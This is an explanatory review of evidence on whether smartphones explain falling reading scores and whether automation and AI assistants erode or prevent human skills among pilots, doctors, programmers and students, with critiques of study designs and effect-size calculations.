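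Recent changes in use fit less well. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of students who spent more than two hours a day on devices for leisure outside school fell by 6 percentage points. Reading fell by 14 points over the same three years, its steepest drop on record. Someone who blames social media in particular can reply that more students spent over an hour a day on social networks. Someone who blames screen time in general has no such reply, unless the harm takes years to appear. (AI chatbots also spread in those three years, and their effect on learning is a separate question.)

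### Other explanations

Maths scores in PISA stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply, which points to the pandemic more than to phones. In the United States, reading scores had recovered among 9-year-olds tested in early 2025, but not among 13-year-olds. The pandemic could explain this difference, because the 9-year-olds were four or five when schools closed in 2020 and most had little schooling to lose, while the 13-year-olds were already in primary school. Phones could also explain it, since fewer 9-year-olds have one.

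But reading scores began to fall before 2020, and the length of school closures is a poor predictor of how far they fell. Colombia and Costa Rica closed their schools for about 20 weeks. Reading scores then fell by 9 points in Colombia and didn't change significantly in Costa Rica. In Sweden, which had no general closures in those months, they fell by 21 points. Student absences may have done more harm than school closures. The share of fourth-grade students who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

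**Schooling.** In the United States, the decline in scores after 2012 also coincided with the end of strict federal penalties for schools with poor test results, which had pushed schools to help their weakest students. That could explain why the weakest students' scores fell furthest, but it can't explain the decline in Iceland. The OECD's evidence on classroom disorder is contradictory. Teachers reported spending 16% of lesson time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018, but students report better discipline in science lessons than in 2015.

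The OECD found that changes in the student population don't explain the overall decline. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from better-off families and by 4 points among disadvantaged students. An influx of poor immigrants who didn't speak the language would have produced a larger drop among the disadvantaged students.

PISA has no consequences for the students who sit it, and in most countries they report trying less hard than in 2018 or 2022. Lower effort could reduce scores without any decline in ability. However, OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that the decline was more often larger among students who took the reading test in the first hour than among those who took it in the second. If students were running out of stamina, the second group should have declined more. Students were also no more likely than before to give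 the same answer all the way down a questionnaire. Average science scores held steady between 2022 and 2025, while reading scores fell in the same test sitting. A general loss of interest should have lowered both. Some students may still give up on long texts in particular, and PISA can't show whether students are unable or unwilling to concentrate on a page.

**Less reading.** Figures from the National Assessment Governing Board (2026) imply that the share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 35% in 1984 to 27% in 2012 and 14% in 2023. The decline therefore began before smartphones, then sped up, from 8 points in 28 years to 13 points in 11 years. Less reading is only partly a rival explanation to phones. If a teenager watches TikTok in the hour when an older sister read novels, the phone caused the decline in skills by displacing reading. In that case, more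 reading practice might repair the damage even if the teenager kept the phone.

The OECD concludes that many small forces pushed in the same direction. This is plausible, but one would also conclude this from data that can't separate the causes. Separating them requires studies that follow the same children over time or change children's access to phones.

### Following the same children

The largest such study in the United States, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, recruited nearly 12,000 children aged nine and ten. In 2025 the paediatrician Jason Nagata and colleagues grouped about 6,500 of them by how their social media use changed up to about age 13. Some 58% used little or none. Use rose to a little over an hour a day for 37% and to about three hours for 6%.

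On tests of reading, vocabulary and memory that use the IQ scale (SD 15), children in the middle group later scored one to two points (about 0.1 SD) lower than those who used little or none. The heaviest users scored up to four or five points (up to 0.3 SD) lower. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for family background.

Adjusting for income and parents' education doesn't remove every difference between families that let a ten-year-old use Instagram and families that don't. A 2022 study by the psychologist Bruno Sauce and colleagues used the same cohort but got a very different result. It followed about 5,000 ABCD children for two years, adjusting for family background and for genetic variants that predict cognitive ability. Children who played more video games gained more in intelligence, and time spent socialising online made no difference. The two teams used different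 outcomes, ages and measures of use. Because such choices can turn a harm into no effect, the cohort doesn't yet offer a dependable estimate of social media's effect.

Suppose, though, that social media caused all of the gaps that Nagata's team found. Most children used too little to lose anything. Taking a loss of 1.5 points (0.10 SD) for the 37% in the middle group and 4 points (0.27 SD) for the 6% who were the heaviest users, the average loss across all the children would be about 0.05 SD.

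### Taking phones out of the classroom

The largest randomised trial included nearly 17,000 students at 10 colleges and universities in India and lasted one semester, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades*. Alp Sungu of the Wharton School, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen randomly assigned whole cohorts either to hand in their phones at the start of class or to keep them (Wharton Magazine, *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades*). Assigning cohorts instead of individuals makes sense because a student can lose focus when a neighbour watches videos.

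Banning phones in class raised grades by 0.086 SD on average, according to the paper as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025). That would move a middle-ranked student up three or four places in a class of 100. Students with weaker earlier grades gained 0.161 SD, according to Silicon Canals. But observers who made spot checks thought the students without phones looked more distracted. Sungu and colleagues suggest that these students missed checking their phones.

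Florida banned phone use during lessons in 2023. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) found significantly higher test scores in a large urban school district there in the ban's second year. NBER's *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement* reports that scores were 0.5 to 1 percentile points above the baseline before the ban and nearly 4 points above it by the last test of 2024–25, which is a rise of about 3 points. Near the middle of a bell curve, one percentile point is about 0.025 SD, so the rise is roughly 0.08 SD, almost the same as in India. But unexcused absences also fell, and Figlio and Özek think this may explain much of the gain. If so, the ban raised scores largely by improving attendance, and the higher scores are weak evidence on whether phones impair thinking.

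The biggest study, by Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), found average effects on test scores close to zero when American schools made students lock their phones in pouches. It used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on schools having adopted the pouches in different years. Phone signals and teachers' reports both confirmed that students used their phones much less. The comparison covered more than 43,000 middle and high schools over three years (Zaske, 2026, *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*), so it should have been able to detect an effect as large as the one found in India. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the comparison schools probably had ordinary phone rules, such as keeping phones in bags. In that case, the study measures the effect of adding pouches to those rules, not the effect of phones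 in a class with no rules.

Evidence from England is mixed. In 2016 the economists Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy compared exam results in 91 English schools before and after they banned phones, and found a gain of about 0.06 standard deviations, concentrated among low achievers. A later study that used the same approach in Sweden found no gain. The SMART Schools study, published in 2025, compared 20 English secondary schools that restricted phones with 10 that allowed them. Among its 1,227 pupils, those at the restrictive schools did no better in English or maths. They also used their phones about as much overall, because they made up the time at home. The study looked at the schools only once, and 30 schools are far too few to detect an effect as small as the one found in India, so its null result is weak evidence against bans.

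The PISA data have the same weakness on a larger scale. Nearly half of students in OECD countries now attend schools that ban phones from the premises, up from 34% in 2022. In these schools, 27% of students report frequent digital distraction, compared with 32% in schools without a ban, and in most countries their science scores are similar or lower. Schools with worse behaviour may be quicker to ban phones, which would hide any benefit of the bans.

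How teachers use phones also matters. LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) describes a study in which older teenagers learned more when teachers built phones into the lesson than when the school banned them.

### How much of the decline could phones explain?

The Indian trial gives the best causal estimate, because it was both randomised and large. It can be set against the fall in PISA reading with a simple formula:

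share explained = (effect of phones in class × increase in the share of students with phones) ÷ size of the decline

Phones would explain 31% of the reading decline if no student had one in class in 2015 and every student had one in 2025. In that case, phones would have lowered scores by 0.086 SD, compared with a total reading decline of 0.28 SD. The actual increase in phones was clearly smaller, because most teenagers in rich countries already had a smartphone in 2015. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

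| Assumption | Loss from phones | Decline in reading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in class went from none to all between 2015 and 2025 | 0.086 SD | 0.28 SD | 31% |
| Phones spread as among US teenagers, from 37% in 2012 to 95% | 0.050 SD | 0.35 SD | 14% |
| The true effect is that of the American pouch study | About 0 | 0.28 SD | About 0% |
| Phones went from none to all, and the loss adds up in full over three school years | 0.258 SD | 0.28 SD | 92% |

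The second row is the most realistic of the four because it starts from the peak in reading and counts only the students who gained a phone after that peak. It still assumes that Indian college grades respond to phones in the same way as 15-year-olds' reading scores, that giving students phones does as much harm as removing them does good, and that no school had a phone ban. College students also differ less in ability than 15-year-olds do, so 0.086 SD is probably a smaller amount of skill for them than for 15-year-olds. Correcting for these points would mostly bring the share below 14%.

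The last row matters because most fears about phones concern slow damage. If distracted students miss a little every year and later lessons build on what they missed, small yearly losses could compound into most of the decline. Florida's larger gain in the second year is compatible with this, but the district also enforced its ban more strictly that year. In the American pouch study, which followed schools for up to three years, average effects on test scores stayed close to zero, which is evidence against a rapid build-up.

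None of these trials changed what teenagers do after school, when they do most of their scrolling and would once have done most of their reading for pleasure. The rough estimate of 0.05 SD from the ABCD children includes use at home. It equals less than a fifth of the fall in PISA reading since 2015, even though it also includes the effects of any differences between light and heavy users that the researchers could not adjust for. Use at home could still matter more for 15-year-olds, who spend longer online than the ABCD children did. Testing this would require randomly assigning teenagers to limits on evening phone use for a year or more and then measuring their reading.

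## Do trained people lose skills when a tool takes over the work?

Phones take up time that people could spend reading or studying, whereas an autopilot does part of a pilot's job, and AI assistants now do part of the job for programmers and doctors. Research on automation is much older than research on AI assistants, and it suggests that some skills fade when people stop using them, mental skills more than physical ones. The evidence on AI is weaker. The result of the best-known study of experts losing a skill to AI has several other possible explanations, and two later studies found no such loss. The clearest experiment measured people's failure to learn something new (never-skilling) rather than the loss of a skill they already had (deskilling).

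### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline crews usually fly by hand only around take-off and landing. To test how this affects their skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation in stages (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but still followed the computer's instructions. Next they had to work out their course from the instruments, and finally they flew with no automation at all.

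*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. With all the automation off, crews must keep a picture of the flight in their heads and update it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

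Casner's team tested each pilot at one point in time and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so these pilots may never have been good at the mental tasks. But research from the 1970s found the same pattern in pilots who had taken a break from flying. Those pilots kept their handling skills, while their memory for procedures and their sense of position got worse within months. Lack of practice therefore seems to be enough to cause the loss.

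Pilots' manual flying skills can suffer too. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less accurately.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why even a modest loss of skill can be dangerous. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator must then handle the rare, hard cases without the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

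The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. People are bad at watching for rare events, so the operator may notice the problem late and need time to work out what is happening. More reliable automation makes this worse because it gives the operator less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

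Air France flight 447 is a well-known example. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and didn't recover, and all 228 people on board died. Airline travel became much safer over the decades in which autopilots took over, so the crash doesn't mean that automation made flying more dangerous overall. Bainbridge argues that the remaining accidents will tend to involve situations the crew has had little practice handling.

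Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated system have usually done the job by hand. They can draw on that experience for years, though their skills may fade (deskilling). Their replacements don't have that experience and may never learn the skills at all (never-skilling), which a company may not discover until its older staff retire.

### Accountants, drivers and search engines

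In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a case study of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When their firm removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. This is closer to true deskilling than the pilot study, because the accountants lost knowledge they once had. But the study covered only one firm and didn't test anyone's skills before and after. In a 2023 paper on the same kind of case, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argued that neither staff nor managers may notice such a loss while the software is still running.

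The direct evidence that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way is fairly thin, though Lenharo's article treats the matter as settled. In 2020 the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found worse spatial memory in those with greater lifetime GPS use. They retested 13 of them three years later, and those who had used GPS most in between had declined most. People with a poor sense of direction might rely on GPS more, which could explain the link, but the heavier users didn't rate their own sense of direction as worse. Following the same people over time was the right approach, but 13 people are too few to settle the question.

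The "Google effect" is the claim that people remember less because they can look things up. It comes from four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011. In one, people typed trivia facts into a computer, and those who thought it would save the facts remembered fewer than those who thought it would erase them. In another, people were slower to name the ink colour of words such as "Google" after hard questions, which suggests that the questions had made them think of computers.

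The experiment with ink colours failed to replicate in 2018, when a large team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Other researchers have reproduced the experiment with saved facts, provided that people trust the computer to save them. But, like the forgotten shopping list, it shows cognitive offloading, not a weaker memory.

Calculators raised similar fears, but here researchers did test the skill itself. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of schoolchildren. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 later studies also found little or no harm to what pupils could do without a calculator.

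Schools kept teaching arithmetic by hand, so these results are reassuring about tools that people use while they continue to practise. They are much weaker evidence about tools that replace practice altogether. Fourth graders are also still mastering basic arithmetic, so the exception in that grade could be a mild case of never-skilling.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The main evidence that AI erodes experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

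*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software was on for some dates and off for others, so they still did some examinations without it. The study compared those unassisted examinations with ones from the three months before the AI was introduced.

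| | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Lenharo reports that performance dropped "whenever the system was unavailable", which sounds like cause and effect. But the study was a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

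On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Or they may have been no busier than before, because the study left out the screening examinations they no longer had to do.

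Differences between the patients may matter more than the workload. People from the waiting list could have had fewer adenomas to find. The later patients were younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, with the odds of finding an adenoma about 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

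The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall decline. Among the 14 men it fell by only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because centres that do unusually well in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

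The most puzzling result is that doctors with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. A similar rise here would have brought the rate to about 36%. The shortfall suggests that something reduced detection both with and without AI, such as a change in the patients. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that the doctors had got worse and that the AI made up only part of the loss. They add that the randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials had also got used to it.

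Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused without the AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. If so, they have developed a habit of looking less carefully, which they could presumably break, though a missed adenoma is equally harmful to the patient whatever the reason.

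### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth (polyp) of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
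|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse or better after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. The study was therefore large enough to cast doubt on a lasting loss of that size.

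However, the Norwegian doctors did their last examinations after they had given up the AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. If doctors look less carefully only while they are used to having the AI, the Norwegian study would miss the effect. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths. And the AI didn't help the experienced doctors at all, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

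The less experienced doctors did benefit from the AI, so they are a better test of whether people come to depend on it. But on average they had 17 months more experience in the last phase than in the first, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the Polish one. It covers three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period. The researchers analysed 4,712 examinations, half with AI and half without. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had high detection rates at the start maintained them. Doctors may also have improved with experience over the three years, which would again hide some deskilling.

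On balance, these studies make a large, lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy unlikely. A smaller loss, or a temporary one while doctors are using AI, is still possible. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test both groups without it.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which avoids most of these problems. The study came out of a research programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that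 could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz about Trio without using AI.

Participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's account. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect size was d = 0.74, so the average participant with AI would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile of those without it. The study had only 52 participants, so the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was only slightly faster, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

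The largest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI had more practice at it. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while those with AI typically ran into one. How people used the assistant also mattered, and those who only asked it to explain concepts did fairly well.

The participants in this trial knew nothing about Trio at the start, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. The AI group learned less than the other group, which is never-skilling, although Lenharo introduces the trial as an investigation of whether programmers are losing skills.

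The trial also lasted only about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the gap would have persisted. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn Trio well. A programmer who needed it at work the next day might have tried harder. But the assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with AI agents, which do more of the work on their own.

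*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts in a field of elite skill practise in a way consistent with using AI. The shift comes from newcomers, the group in which Bainbridge would expect the trouble, and not from established users changing their habits. Field data like this can show whether people practise differently now but not why, so the study doesn't establish that AI caused the shift.

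In medicine, there is hardly any evidence on never-skilling, where people who train with AI never learn to do the work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, but the study included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, identifies how well doctors perform without AI after training with it as the priority for future research.

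### Consultants and customer-service workers

People can also do better work with AI without learning anything from it. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which consultants at BCG were given data science tasks outside their normal skills. One group got ChatGPT and a short training session in using it. The other got training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and similar resources.

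With ChatGPT, the consultants scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than the comparison group. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

This is weaker evidence of harm than the Trio experiment. The consultants with ChatGPT didn't do worse than the others without it, and they hadn't lost a skill, because most of them had never been able to code. The harm would come if a manager concluded from their work that they now understood data science. They also became worse than the comparison group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which is a disadvantage for someone who depends on it. The trial had an unusually high dropout rate, with only 487 of the 986 consultants handing in work.

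Customer-service workers did seem to learn from AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents using it resolved 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When outages forced agents to work without the assistant, they kept some of their gains, according to Tsipursky (2026) in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*.

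This is the best evidence against the idea that AI always prevents people from learning. The agents were doing their real jobs, many of them for months, and less experienced agents started to communicate more like the best ones. Tsipursky warns that the study covers one type of work at one firm and that outages are a weaker test than a long-term randomised trial. An outage also shows only whether agents can manage for a short while. And the result mostly concerns beginners learning a skill, so we can't tell from it whether the most experienced agents, who had little to gain from the suggestions, slowly got worse at writing their own replies.

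### When losing a skill is acceptable

Some people reply that losing a skill to a better tool is often fine. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) argues that not all deskilling is bad and that what matters is who decides when a skill has stopped being useful. The accountants Rinta-Kahila studied probably had little say in that decision, since employers usually decide which software to introduce or withdraw.

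In keyhole surgery, surgeons work through small cuts with a camera and long instruments instead of opening the abdomen. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). The technology had improved so much that surgeons could deal with many of those complications through the small cuts.

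Chehade's example is one surgeon's recollection, and it is slightly oversimplified. Surgeons still switch to open surgery in a few per cent of keyhole gallbladder removals. During those fifteen or twenty years, hospitals could also rely on many older surgeons who had trained in open surgery to step in. If those surgeons had retired faster than the technology improved, patients would have been in danger.

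The example suggests a test for other skills: how often does the tool fail, and does a person then have to step in? Colonoscopy shows how the first part works. Suppose the whole Polish drop is real and caused by AI, so that doctors find adenomas in 6.0 points fewer patients whenever it is off. AI still improves detection overall if it is on often enough:

break-even share of examinations with AI = loss without AI ÷ (gain with AI + loss without AI)

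| Assumption about the gain with AI | Gain | AI must be on in more than |
|---|---|---|
| The randomised trials are right | +8.1 points | 43% of examinations |
| Doctors without AI in those trials had already lost 6.0 points | +2.1 points | 74% of examinations |
| The Polish results with AI on are typical | −3.1 points | No share is enough |

The third row probably reflects something else that changed in Poland that winter, so it should count for little. In the first two rows, a clinic that uses AI for nearly every patient would benefit overall even if its doctors had become worse at working without it, but a clinic that uses it on alternate days might not.

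This calculation covers only the times when people know the AI is off, but tools also fail without warning. If the AI overlooks an adenoma while it is running, the doctor has to spot it unaided. Similarly, a programmer who checks AI-written code needs debugging skills every day, not just during an outage, and debugging is where the participants with AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind. Losing the skill would be harmless only if the code became so reliable that nobody had to check it, or if enough other people could still check it.

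## Do students learn less when they use AI?

People at work mostly use AI to get something finished, but teachers set homework so that students get practice. Students who hand their homework to an AI assistant get better marks for it, but a trial in Turkey and a much larger study in China both found that students then did worse in exams taken without AI. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the largest estimates come from data with some puzzling features. Students who use AI more like a tutor seem to lose little, and in some experiments they learned more.

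The harm in question is mostly never-skilling, since homework usually covers material that students are still learning.

### A maths trial in Turkey

In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise maths in one of three ways. One group had only a textbook, another could use a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had an AI tutor that gave hints but not answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The table shows the results, as reported in Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*.

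| Group | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| AI tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the textbook group's average. If that group had averaged 50 marks out of 100 in the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged 41.5.

The tutor avoided the harm, and people often cite this as good news for AI in schools. But although its users scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, they did no better in the exam. Practice scores are therefore almost useless as a measure of learning when an AI is helping.

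Students took the exam right after practicing, so the trial shows that they learned less from one session, but it can't show what happens over a school year. The researchers also chose the tools, whereas most teenagers pick their own.

### A county in China

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines a 30-month period in which students used whatever AI they liked. The data come from a county in central China with more than a million people and an income per person slightly below $6,000 a year. In June 2025 the local education bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 and asked when they had first used generative AI. It also supplied their monthly closed-book exam results, homework scores and the times they opened and submitted each assignment. The share of students using AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. The most popular tools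 were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Students started using AI in different months, so the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. For students who started in September 2024, for example, they measured the change in scores from August 2024 to each later month. They subtracted the change over the same months among students who never used AI. They repeated this for every starting month and averaged the results for students who had been using AI for the same length of time. A score of 100 is the average for students not using AI, so a loss of 20 points is 20% of that average.

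| Outcome | Effect of AI use | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per assignment | 64 minutes down to about 45 | 6–10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |

The loss in monthly exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off. The loss in entrance exam scores took longer to appear. This may be because entrance exams cover several years of material, most of which a student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned. Entrance exam scores were 7% lower on average across all students who had taken up AI, including recent starters.

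Students who used AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5% in monthly exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. The loss was largest in social-science subjects (27%) and smallest in Chinese (9%). Younger students lost more than older ones, and boys slightly more than girls, mainly because boys used AI more. The strongest third of students lost 24%, compared with 16% for the weakest third. In the phone-ban studies, by contrast, weak students gained most from the bans.

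### Signs that students outsource their homework

Students who seem to have let AI do the work accounted for most of the loss. Strömberg and colleagues count anyone who finished their assignments in less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, because even the fastest non-users needed longer. By this measure, 58% of all AI users outsourced their work, as did 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months. Half of these longer-term users took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing.

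The scores fit well with the explanation that these students copied their answers, though nobody observed them copying. The fast finishers' homework marks were about what AI tools achieve on similar questions, but their exam marks were extremely low. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks tended to do worst in exams, whereas non-users with better homework marks tended to do better, as one would expect.

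The size of the fall in exam scores is harder to explain, because students saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week on homework, or 5–6% of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues point out that answering questions teaches more than the same time spent on other kinds of study. They also suspect that students who outsource their weekend assignments do the same with smaller tasks during the week, and may then learn less from lessons.

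Teachers may not notice a fall of 20%, because each usually sees only one subject, and even among non-users a single subject score falls by that much over six months in about 4% of cases. The county's average also fell slowly, because most students started using AI late. AI had lowered it by an estimated 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025. Students may not notice either. In the Turkish trial, those who had used the chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less.

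### How big is a 20% loss?

Strömberg and colleagues calculate that the 20% drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for education research. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile.

That figure is based on the spread of students' averages over seven to nine subjects. Most other studies measure a single subject, where scores are about twice as spread out, because high and low results can cancel out in an average. On that scale the same loss is about 0.7 SD, and the middle student would drop to about the 24th percentile.

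| Measure | Loss, as % of average | SD of the scores | Loss in SD | New rank of a middle student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all subjects | 20 | 14.7 | 1.4 | 8th percentile |
| Typical single subject | 20 | About 29 | 0.7 | 24th percentile |
| Maths | 22 | 26.2 | 0.84 | 20th percentile |
| English | 17 | 24.6 | 0.69 | 25th percentile |
| Chinese | 9 | 20.6 | 0.44 | 33rd percentile |

The 1.4 figure is right for a student's overall class rank, but 0.7 is better for comparing the study with others. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* (2026), by the economist Gabriel Demombynes, compares the 1.4 loss with a gain of 0.31 SD in a study of AI-based tutoring in Nigeria, and describes the gain as less than a quarter of the loss. If 0.7 is used instead, the gain is a little under half of the loss.

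Even 0.7 standard deviations is eight times the gain from removing phones from Indian classrooms and two and a half times the ten-year fall in PISA reading scores.

The spread of 14.7 also includes months after students started using AI, and AI use widened the gap between students. In September 2022, the SD of the average score was only about 11 among the grades with data that far back. With that SD, the loss would be 1.8 SD, and the middle student would drop to about the 4th percentile.

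### How well the Chinese study holds up

The estimate of this large effect depends on the assumption that, without AI, users' scores would have followed the same path as never-users' scores. Nobody can test this directly, but Strömberg and colleagues make a good case for it. Before they took up AI, future users scored almost the same as never-users, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. The groups also had similar family backgrounds.

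By June 2025 only a fifth of students had never used AI, and they might have been unusual in ways that family background and earlier scores don't show. The study therefore added to the comparison group students who had not started yet but did so later. The estimated loss stayed at 20%.

Demombynes also objects that something else may have caused both the AI use and the lower scores. In parts of China, many parents leave home to work elsewhere, and their children's results suffer. A child whose mother leaves in March might turn to a chatbot in April and do badly in May. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large drops hardly ever happen without AI. Scores fell by more than 20% over six months for only five students who weren't using it. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family troubles often caused such drops, the data from those years should contain many of them. The World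 Bank article accepts that such shocks can't explain the whole loss but says they may account for a small part of it.

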